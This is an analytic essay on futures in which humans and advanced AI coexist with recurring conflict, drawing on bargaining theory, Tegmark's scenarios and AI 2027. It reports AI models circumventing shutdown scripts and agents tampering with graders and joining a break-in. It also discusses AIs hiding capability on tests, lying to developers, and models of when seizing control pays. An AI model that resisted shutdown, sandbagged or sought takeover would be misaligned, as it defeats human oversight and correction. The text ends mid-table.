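# Long-run coexistence of humans and advanced AI with continuing conflict: mechanisms, scenarios and comparison with utopia and extinction

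## What a mixed outcome is, and which kinds have been described

A mixed outcome is a long-run future in which humanity survives alongside powerful AI, with lasting benefits and lasting harms. An example would be a century in which AI systems cure most cancers and also run a permanent industry of fraud. A mixed outcome falls between utopia, in which AI helps people live well and little goes wrong, and human extinction.

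Coexistence with conflict is the kind of mixed outcome in which humans keep real bargaining power and conflicts recur without catastrophe. For example, AI systems that run the ports might stop work every few years in a dispute with governments over electricity and computer chips. They would resume after a settlement because people still control the chip factories. Both sides would lose something in each dispute, and neither could dictate the result.

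A catastrophe is human extinction, the death of a large share of humanity, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. An engineered pandemic that kills half the world's people is a clear example. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to shape one's own future, whether or not anyone dies. For example, parliaments might still meet but pass whatever their AI advisers draft, because no member can check the drafts or replace the advisers.

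These definitions overlap on purpose. Permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, yet people might live long and pleasant lives under it, so the same future can be both a mixed outcome and a catastrophe. Whether "catastrophe" is a fair word for such a future is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Whether a comfortable humanity without power fits that definition depends on what one finds desirable.

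The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* examines this case. It supposes that AIs care slightly about human welfare. Giving people good lives would take almost none of the AIs' resources, so they do it and keep nearly everything else in a reachable universe of about four billion galaxies. Nobody need suffer, but no human mind can ever grow to rival the strongest AIs, because the AIs own the matter and energy needed for that growth.

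*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, which is illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, which takes away their capacity to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, which takes away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. The comfortable humanity of the essay suffers disenfranchisement and perhaps domination, but not incapacitation. Bales leaves open how bad each is, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts as disempowerment the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the mechanisms that could restore it. There is still a practical reason for the stricter usage, because people in that position depend on their treatment staying good and can do nothing if it gets worse.

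### Four questions

Existing schemes for classifying AI outcomes tend to leave out mixed ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides scenarios by whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, and whether its goals suit human flourishing. It counts every world without a takeover as free of existential risk from AI, whatever else goes wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion instead. Some experts expect the first builder of advanced AI to overpower all rivals, some expect extinction or permanent disempowerment, and others expect AI to take over many jobs while civilisation carries on much as before. A world of recurring, limited struggles with AI fits none of these categories well.

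Mixed outcomes differ in who holds power, how much harm occurs, whether anyone can repair the harm, and whether the arrangement lasts. These features can vary independently. Two societies might each lose ten thousand people a year to accidents with autonomous machines, yet have very different prospects if one investigates every accident and corrects the machines while the other can no longer alter them.

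More than one party can hold power. Bales distinguishes power over others from the power to do things, and only power over others always has a loser. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years of life in which to do things of their own. AI systems could likewise become very capable without making people less capable, although they might also become so by taking land, energy or money that people need.

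### Three kinds of conflict

"Conflict with AI" often refers to different kinds of conflict. In conflict between humans and AI, a system pursues something its makers did not want, and people try to stop it. In conflict between humans who use AI, the system may do exactly what its owner asks. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes one form of this second kind, in which the danger comes from the AI systems' loyalty. A few executives secretly train the systems to feign obedience to the company and the government while serving only the executives.

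A separate literature covers conflict between AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" only for cases where AI agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate where they should compete, as sellers in a market should. They also stress that aligning each AI with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. For example, military systems that perfectly obey two hostile states can still fight each other.

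The distinction matters for remedies because better methods for making AI obedient would reduce conflict between humans and AI, but would also give an ambitious general a more dependable army. Even for the worst case, the killing of all or almost all humans, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scenarios by whether anyone intended it and, if so, whether the intent lay with states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself.

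### Misaligned AI and the pull towards power

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or conduct diverge from what its developers or society intend. The divergence can be trivial. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

Developers cannot write the right goals directly into a modern AI system, because they do not program it line by line. The system is a neural network, a vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well. AI 2027 describes training that first teaches the network to predict text, then to respond to instructions, and then to follow a document of rules and principles. Developers can check whether the system's behavior fits the document, but they cannot yet look inside the network and confirm, for example, that it has learned to be honest in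 general rather than only where tests can catch dishonesty.

Thorstad uses published experiments to illustrate two ways training can go wrong. One is reward mis-specification, where developers reward a stand-in for what they want. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is sound but the agent learns a goal that leads to the wrong behaviour in new surroundings. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

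Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced AI, because the agents were very simple and language models understand what people mean. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. His point about understanding is fair, but a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were capable, and they did real harm to an outside company, though it was very far from a catastrophe.

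Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. It is the usual explanation for why misaligned systems with unrelated aims would all end up at odds with people, which misalignment alone does not explain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these steps as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could make progress after being switched off.

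How much follows from this? Thorstad separates three claims that the literature tends to blur:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might show similar restraint. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional and in need of testing. It also cites the objection that agents with different goals may well choose different intermediate strategies.

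How much control an AI has reason to seek also depends heavily on the scope of its goals. Bales contrasts a trading system that must advise on one deal within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, forever, by any means. The first has little reason to control anything beyond its task, while the second may treat even slight human interference as an obstacle to its goal.

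Tests of shutdown avoidance have had mixed results. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared, so confusion about the instructions probably explains much of the result. Thorstad adds that nothing important was at stake in the task. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens this objection, although it was not a test of shutdown.

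The difference between Thorstad's second and third claims matters most for mixed outcomes. If AI systems seek some resources and resist some interference, people will clash with them repeatedly over particular things, but if they seek unlimited power and are strong enough to take it, the result is catastrophe. Coexistence with conflict therefore requires either AI systems that seek only limited power, or humans and rival systems strong enough to stop them.

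### The prisoner's dilemma

Even two parties with limited aims can end up in a ruinous fight. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. In the table, the first number is the value of the result to the humans and the second is its value to the AI. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

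| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by showing restraint. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 by showing restraint. Attacking is better for them in both cases. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

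The trap depends on the payoffs. Suppose a surprise attack destroys much of what the attacker wanted, so the attack is worth 2 instead of 5. Each side then does best by holding back if the other does, and peace can hold as long as each expects restraint from the other. Bales gives reasons to think the real payoffs may be closer to these: war damages even the winner, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and trade may be a less wasteful way to benefit from human labour. The table also assumes a single encounter and no enforceable agreement, whereas models of bargaining start from the deals rivals could make to avoid fighting.

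### From Butler to AI 2027

The idea that people might live on under machines stronger than themselves is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler described it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. He argued that machines improve much faster than animals and will in time hold supremacy over the earth, and that man will then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected the machines to be kind out of self-interest, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. If humanity died out, he thought, they would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse.

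Butler also saw that the argument could fail once machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought this very remote, though he noticed that machinery was already helping to make machinery. Despite the comfortable future it describes, his letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he presents the same contented domestication as a danger and has it called a "dishonourable" future. Butler was thus the first to describe comfortable powerlessness, and he also began the dispute over it. Lo and Zhao take up his conjecture as a question for evolutionary modelling and answer that dependence protects people only under conditions that may not last.

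The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised each in a line or two. In these scenarios, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and uploads are human minds that run on computers. The table sorts the twelve by the four questions. Conn's summaries contain little about repair or duration, so most entries in the last two columns are inferences.

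| Scenario | Who holds power | Harm to people | Who can repair it | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Little | Owners, through property rights | While those rights hold |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI | Strict rules, which most people welcome | The AI | While the AI wishes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | Little | All of them | Unclear |
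| Gatekeeper | An AI with one task; otherwise people | Technology stops advancing | People, within that limit | Yes |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | Little; control is partly an illusion | The AI | While the AI wishes |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine an AI | Depends on those people | Those people | While the confinement holds |
| Conquerors | AI | Extinction | Nobody | Yes |
| Descendants | AI | Extinction, with a gentle exit | Nobody | Yes |
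| Zookeeper | An AI | Some people survive, in misery | The AI | While the AI wishes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Repression | The state | Yes |
| Reversion | People without modern technology | Loss of that technology | People, with simple means | Unclear |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | Extinction, without superintelligence | Nobody | Yes |

Three of the twelve scenarios end in extinction and two are called utopias, which leaves seven in between. Two of the seven, 1984 and Reversion, contain no superintelligence, so five are mixed outcomes in the broad sense. Of these five, Zookeeper is a catastrophe on any definition, and Benevolent dictator and Protector god are too if permanent loss of control counts as one. None of the twelve is a clear case of coexistence with conflict. That would require several independent powers, which the libertarian utopia has, but in Conn's summary they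 live in peace.

The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the more hopeful of its two, gives the year-by-year detail that Tegmark's sketches leave out. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. The story then splits into the "race" and "slowdown" endings. In the slowdown, OpenBrain returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read and uses it to build a series of better-aligned successors, up to a superintelligence called Safer-4. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls these systems.

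China's best AI, DeepCent-2, is secretly misaligned. It privately admits this to Safer-4, the American AI, and offers a deal. DeepCent-2 cares little about the Earth or the Chinese population; it wants resources in space for endless research. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of those resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two AIs do not trust each other, so they design a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. China's leaders hear only a decoy version of the treaty. By 2029 poverty has disappeared, many people live on a basic income, and wealth is more unequal than ever. In 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs topples the Chinese government.

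In this ending, a small committee holds power, and ordinary people are safe and rich but have little say over the AIs. AI 2027 presents this arrangement as unsustainable. Sooner or later, it says, the committee must either hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, and it treats both as plausible. It also calls the ending a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through", with optimistic technical assumptions, and a note says this ending was harder to write than the other because it meant steering a difficult situation towards a good result. The ending is therefore poor evidence that such a future is likely. Unlike Tegmark's list, however, it includes a misaligned superintelligence that settles for a share because a stronger rival stands in its way.

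## Why rivals usually settle, and when humans and AI would fight

The two rival superintelligences at the end of AI 2027 divide space between them instead of fighting over it. Most rivals do something similar, because a war uses up part of what they are fighting for, and both would gain by agreeing on a division instead. To explain why wars still happen, the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a small bargaining model to examine what stops two sides who know that war is destructive from finding a deal they would both prefer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied the model to humans and AI and concluded that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large between them.

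### The bargaining range

In Fearon's simplest example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than that leaves both better off than fighting.

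Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a share d of the prize and the winner takes the remaining 1 − d. If side A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A on average, and A will accept any share at least that large. War is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B, who must keep at least that much, so A can get at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The divisions between these two limits form the bargaining range, and both sides prefer any of them to fighting. The upper limit minus the lower is d, whatever p is, so the two sides are in effect bargaining over the share that war would destroy.

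If the two sides have even odds and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A's share in a settlement is between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is instead an AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the prize, its share is between about 0.98 and 0.99, and humans get between about 0.01 and 0.02. Both sides still do better by settling than by fighting, but the terms are very poor for humans.

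How poor a settlement is for humans depends on what they need. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this may be less than they had before AI existed. An AI that could outbid people for land and energy would worsen their position even if it never attacked them. Both sides might then willingly accept a peace that left humans worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

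A bargaining range depends on three assumptions, which Fearon thinks are mild for states. There must be some true chance that each side would win, the prize must be divisible, and neither side may prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a safe share of the same average value. Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible exception to the last assumption, which is less safe to make about an AI. An AI whose goal required control of everything would gain nothing from half, so it would have no reason to settle for that. But Fearon measures the losses from war against what a side stands to gain, and an AI that cared little about the Earth would find even a small war over it not worth fighting.

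### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about p. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 60%, while humans put it at 30% and their own at 70%. The AI would accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize, and humans would accept no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These shares add up to 1.04, so no division of the prize satisfies both sides.

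In general, no deal exists if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. This threshold is 0.25 in this case, and it is lower when war is less destructive. If war would destroy only 1% of the prize, a gap of just over one percentage point is enough to rule out a deal.

Goldstein expects large gaps, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and the fighting might be over data and networks instead of land. Biological weapons that would cripple an army might do nothing to a computer. Developers also have little insight into the strategies an AI system learns in training, and it may behave unexpectedly outside the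 conditions they tested.

For these reasons, the winner would be hard to predict, but two equally uncertain sides could still arrive at the same estimate and make a deal. Goldstein therefore adds reasons why their estimates would err in different directions. AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans. Many people doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent, and leaders who share that doubt may treat human victory as certain. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

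Fearon holds such explanations to a stricter test, because rivals can talk to each other. Two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he asks what keeps them from sharing what they know. He argues that each side gets better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. In his formal version, one side makes a demand without knowing how much the other would suffer from a war. A bigger demand brings more if the other side accepts it, but also raises the risk of a fight. If the other side can speak first, it will claim that it would suffer little, whether or not this is true. Fearon proves that such talk leaves the risk of war unchanged, provided the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

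An AI might have a reason to understate its strength. Mohseni considers a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A highly capable AI would then gain by doing badly on tests, unless hiding its ability has serious drawbacks or the tests are good at exposing it. A well-aligned AI that values continuing its work has the same incentive, so concealment does not prove hostile intent. Concealment can still lead humans to overrate their chances in a conflict, which is the kind of disagreement that prevents a deal.

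There is little historical evidence that secrets about military strength cause wars. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent stand firm in a crisis and concluded that it was stronger than they had thought. He suspects that disagreements about strength arise more often because people judge complicated situations differently. That supports Goldstein's concern about different ways of reasoning more than his concern about bluffing.

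### Fear of the first strike

Even two sides that agree on the odds can face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on a promise of peace.

The advantage of surprise has to be large to rule out every deal. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, and each side wins 65% of the time if it strikes first and 35% if it strikes second. Each side could then expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize from a surprise attack, and no division gives both sides that much. The cut-off is again d/(1 − d), so with these figures peace fails once striking first, rather than second, adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance of winning. A cyberattack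 might give an advantage this large if it could disable power grids or data centres before their owners could respond.

Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks a smaller first-strike advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other mistakes more likely to lead to war.

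### When power is shifting

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight. Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize of size 1 in each of two rounds. Humans would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 0.2 chance in the second. A war in the first round decides who gets both prizes and destroys a fifth of each. The table shows how much humans can expect to get.

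| | First round | Second round | Total for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Peace, and the AI makes the final offer later | At most 1 | 0.16 | At most 1.16 |
| Peace, and the AI has bound itself to its most generous later terms | At most 1 | 0.36 | At most 1.36 |

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in each of the two rounds, or 1.28 in total. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can offer them in the first round is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second round, humans could expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from fighting, so an AI that makes the final offer need not give them more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to humans, and they do better by attacking while they are strong.

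An early war is also bad for the AI, which can expect only 0.32 from it. In the second round, the AI would give up as much as 0.36 to avoid fighting. If it could commit to those terms in advance, humans would get 1.36 and the AI 0.64, and both would be better off than with war. But once the AI has become stronger, nobody can make it keep to the terms.

A fall in humans' chance of winning to 0.2 makes war worthwhile for them, but a moderate decline would not. If humans get the first prize, they still need at least 0.28 in the second round to prefer peace. If their later chance of winning were above 0.35, even the AI's least generous offer would give them that much.

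In Fearon's own version, the rounds go on forever and the balance of power changes once, after the first round. The declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the damage a war would do to the declining side, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next round relative to the present one. If they care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. A modest one-time rise in power can then be enough to trigger an attack, because the damage from one war is small compared with permanently worse terms.

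In a preventive attack, a declining side fights before its rival grows stronger. Fearon argues that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. Similarly, humans might attack an AI that had no plans to harm them if they expected it to set the terms of every later agreement.

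Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts in favour of AI. AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also begin to improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Faster shifts are more dangerous because the declining side has less time to find allies or reach a settlement. One of his historical examples of trying to prevent a shift is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

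A preventive attack on an AI might just mean halting its development. Mohseni models this choice and finds that humans halt when they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one. If some later division would have suited both sides better, halting is wasteful, and a credible promise could have prevented it. But whatever enforces the promise must restrain an AI that may one day outthink the enforcer. Mohseni therefore argues for creating such safeguards early, while humans can still refuse to continue development.

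States that compete to build AI face the same problem with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. It finds that making a credible promise would be difficult, though perhaps feasible, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such a lead and abuse it. Promises are more useful when adversaries are unsure, since a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. Uncertainty can help to keep the peace when power is shifting, even though disagreement about the odds makes war more likely.

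Power shifts alone may not explain why states go to war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. He also notes that a rising state can limit its own growth to avoid an attack. An AI could have the same reason to accept a limit on its computing power, if humans could verify that it complied.

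### Bargaining over the off-switch

Some concessions change the balance of power. The Golan Heights are a standard example, since whoever holds the high ground is better placed to win the next war. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Goldstein thinks two disputes with AI would work this way. Humans would want to be able to switch a powerful AI off, and the AI would want to keep working towards its goals. The AI might also want to improve itself, which humans would want to prevent because it would make the AI stronger. Whichever side gives way would be weaker in later disputes. Goldstein thinks compromise would be unusually difficult here, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. The *Conflict* section of an AI safety textbook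 lists issues that the parties cannot split as one cause of conflict, and an off-switch looks like such an issue.

The risk of being switched off can still vary. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when an AI would gain by removing the switch. In the model, an AI receives one unit of reward per step, and humans may shut it down at any step. It can also give up some reward once to seize control, after which humans can no longer shut it down. If the AI values each step at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it, and a takeover is worth 99 units minus the reward it gives up. It therefore gains from a takeover if it gives up less than about 49 units.

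By the same formula, if humans cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, for example by agreeing to use the switch only after a hearing, cooperation becomes worth about 91 units. A takeover would then be worthwhile for the AI only if it lost no more than about 8 units in carrying it out. In this compromise, humans would give up some control but keep the switch, and an attack would become much less attractive.

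Saklakov is more pessimistic, arguing that no stable peace exists if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because humans who foresee an attack will strike first. But his model assumes that humans can only trust the AI or attack it, and that the AI always succeeds if it tries to take control. Suppose instead that it fails half the time and is shut down when it fails. Even before subtracting any losses from fighting, the attempt is then worth 49.5 units, slightly less than cooperation, so the AI has no reason to try. His result therefore applies best to an AI that is sure of winning.

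Self-improvement is harder to divide into safe portions than computer chips are. Fearon notes that concessions over territory lead to war only if the smallest feasible transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. Humans could give an AI a few more chips at a time and stop if it broke its promises. But a new training method might double its abilities overnight, and nobody could take that knowledge back.

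### Keeping a war limited

Once fighting has begun, both sides may still want to keep it from destroying everything. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by matching the other's choice, here either restraint or total war. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to humans, and the second is its value to the AI.

| | AI wages total war | AI wages limited war |
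|---|---|---|
| **Humans wage total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans wage limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Let q be the chance that the other side shows restraint. Limited war is then worth 0.4q, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. The two are equal at q = 0.5, so each side does better with restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If total war against a restrained opponent were worth 0.35 instead of 0.3, the threshold would be about 67%.

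Fearon doubts that a game like this explains wars between states, because two governments that both want the better result should be able to reach it by talking. With Goldstein's payoffs, however, a promise of restraint is weak evidence of what a side plans to do. A side that plans total war gets 0.3 if its opponent is restrained and only 0.1 otherwise, so it would also promise restraint.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that enemies often rely on focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone without discussion. When people are offered a prize if they all name the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on poison gas can be a focal point. Each side recognises the limit, expects the other to respect it, and knows at once when somebody has broken it. During the Korean War, for example, China and the United States kept their fighting to Korea.

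Schelling added that such limits work better when they apply to both sides, and Goldstein thinks humans and AI would have trouble meeting that condition. Human armies can spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to protect, but any general-purpose AI might be able to fight, and AIs might have no families or cities to spare in return. Data centres may be in cities, so attacking them could kill many people. Distance weakens a human army as it advances but matters little on a computer network. Even repeated retaliation in kind requires some agreement on which of the AI's losses would match a bombed town.

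Goldstein exaggerates how little the two sides would have in common. AI systems run on physical machines, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. Large data centres and chip factories are conspicuous, expensive and slow to rebuild. A nuclear explosion would destroy a data centre along with the houses around it, though Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons might be no more threatening to AI than other weapons. Humans and AI could plausibly recognise a rule against attacking hospitals or the stores that hold the AIs' only copies of themselves. But they would have no history of keeping such rules, and it would be dangerous to start building one during their first war.

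### Testing the remedies

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each cause of war. He recommends reducing disagreement through better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence more as humans do. These measures would help if both sides believed the results. But better information doesn't ease the commitment problem and may make it worse. In the two-round example, humans attack because they know exactly how quickly their position is weakening. Mohseni adds that a rule to halt AI based on capability alone would encourage capable systems to fail the tests on purpose.

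To limit power shifts, Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and keeping AI systems from improving AI systems. This addresses the cause directly, and a partial slowdown can be enough, as the example with a later chance of 0.35 shows. Its main weakness is that competing companies and governments must all keep to the limit. Even with a slowdown, humans could lose a little power each year, never have reason to fight, and still end up with the 1% or 2% share.

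To limit a war that does break out, Goldstein suggests separating civilian AIs from military ones and publishing price lists that match, for example, each human city to a particular group of computers. He takes the idea of price lists from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed it in 1955. The lists take few resources to make, and they define an equivalence between human and AI losses where no natural one exists. But they also explicitly make innocent people hostages.

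He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica. A visible border would help both sides see where a war should stop. But a territory with its own power stations and factories would also make the AIs harder to switch off, so handing it over would be another concession that shifts power. The plan looks safer if humans keep control of something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips.

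Goldstein also proposes building AIs on many different designs so that they find it hard to combine against humans. This would make treaties harder to secure, because if AIs cannot act together, no AI representative can promise that the others will keep one. He hopes to extend the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, by giving AIs a vote in existing states or a democratic state of their own. The evidence for that finding comes from human societies, and it is unclear what one vote each would mean for software that can copy itself. Goldstein also recommends giving AIs property and contract rights, so that they could trade and would have more to lose from a war.

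### How far the model reaches

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. Weaker systems could not fight a war, and vastly stronger ones would lose almost nothing by fighting one, which he compares to people stepping on an anthill. As the cost d approaches zero, so does the width of the bargaining range, and the fate of humans then depends on the AI's goals. Goldstein describes the middle ground between these extremes as wide, but his own case for rapid power shifts implies that AI might pass through it quickly.

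The model also treats humanity and AI as two parties that can each make decisions. Goldstein answers that AIs would not need a government to fight. They might start with strikes at companies that use them, then pool money and protect one another, or they might fight a guerrilla war inside a human state. That is plausible, but settling a conflict takes more organisation than starting one, and a scattered AI uprising might have no one with the authority to accept a settlement. Human leaders can also benefit from wars whose harms fall on others, and Goldstein worries that some would attack AI to distract voters from unemployment.

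The model also cannot predict when a war will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. For humans and AI, the model is useful for showing which changes would make fighting more tempting. The most worrying are sudden jumps in AI power and weapons that favor surprise attacks.

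### Scenario: an armed truce

In an armed truce, rivals deter each other and fight only within limits. Suppose an alliance of AI systems controls forty large data centres in a thinly populated desert and the solar farms that power them. The alliance could disable most of the world's ports and banks. Human governments hold the only factories that make advanced chips, and their missiles can reach every one of the alliance's data centres. Each side believes that it has about an even chance of winning a war and that the war would ruin much of what it wants.

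They agree on a border and a published list of forbidden targets. The AIs leave hospitals, water systems and nuclear plants alone, and the governments spare the two vaults that hold the alliance's backup copies. Chips cross the border in monthly shipments small enough that no single one changes the odds much. In return, the alliance runs weather forecasts and designs medicines. Human inspectors count its machines and measure its electricity use.

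Every few years something goes wrong. In one dispute over a reduced shipment, the alliance closes eleven ports for nine days. Several cities run short of insulin, and about three hundred people die. The governments destroy one data centre that the list does not protect, the alliance reopens the ports, and chip deliveries resume at a slightly higher level. Both sides spend heavily on defence, and people near the border practise evacuation. If the inspectors found a secret training run that would soon give the alliance a 90% chance of winning, the governments would have a strong reason to attack before it finished. They therefore check the power records every night.

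## Whether trade and legal rights can keep the peace

In an armed truce, each side holds back because of what the other could destroy. Trade might give both sides another reason to hold back, because an attack would end a profitable relationship. Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib develop this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which proposes that governments let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument is based only on human safety, so it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

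### Why present law favours attack

Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, retrain, restrict or delete it, and courts and police will side with the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein think this gives companies a strong reason to get rid of even a mildly misaligned system. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. The company keeps the whole benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old system fights back.

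The AI cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted or retrained. If it resists one company, it can expect governments to support the company. Each side therefore has reason to make any attack decisive. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. Either side can instead ignore the other. Each cell of the table again gives the value to humans first.

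| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
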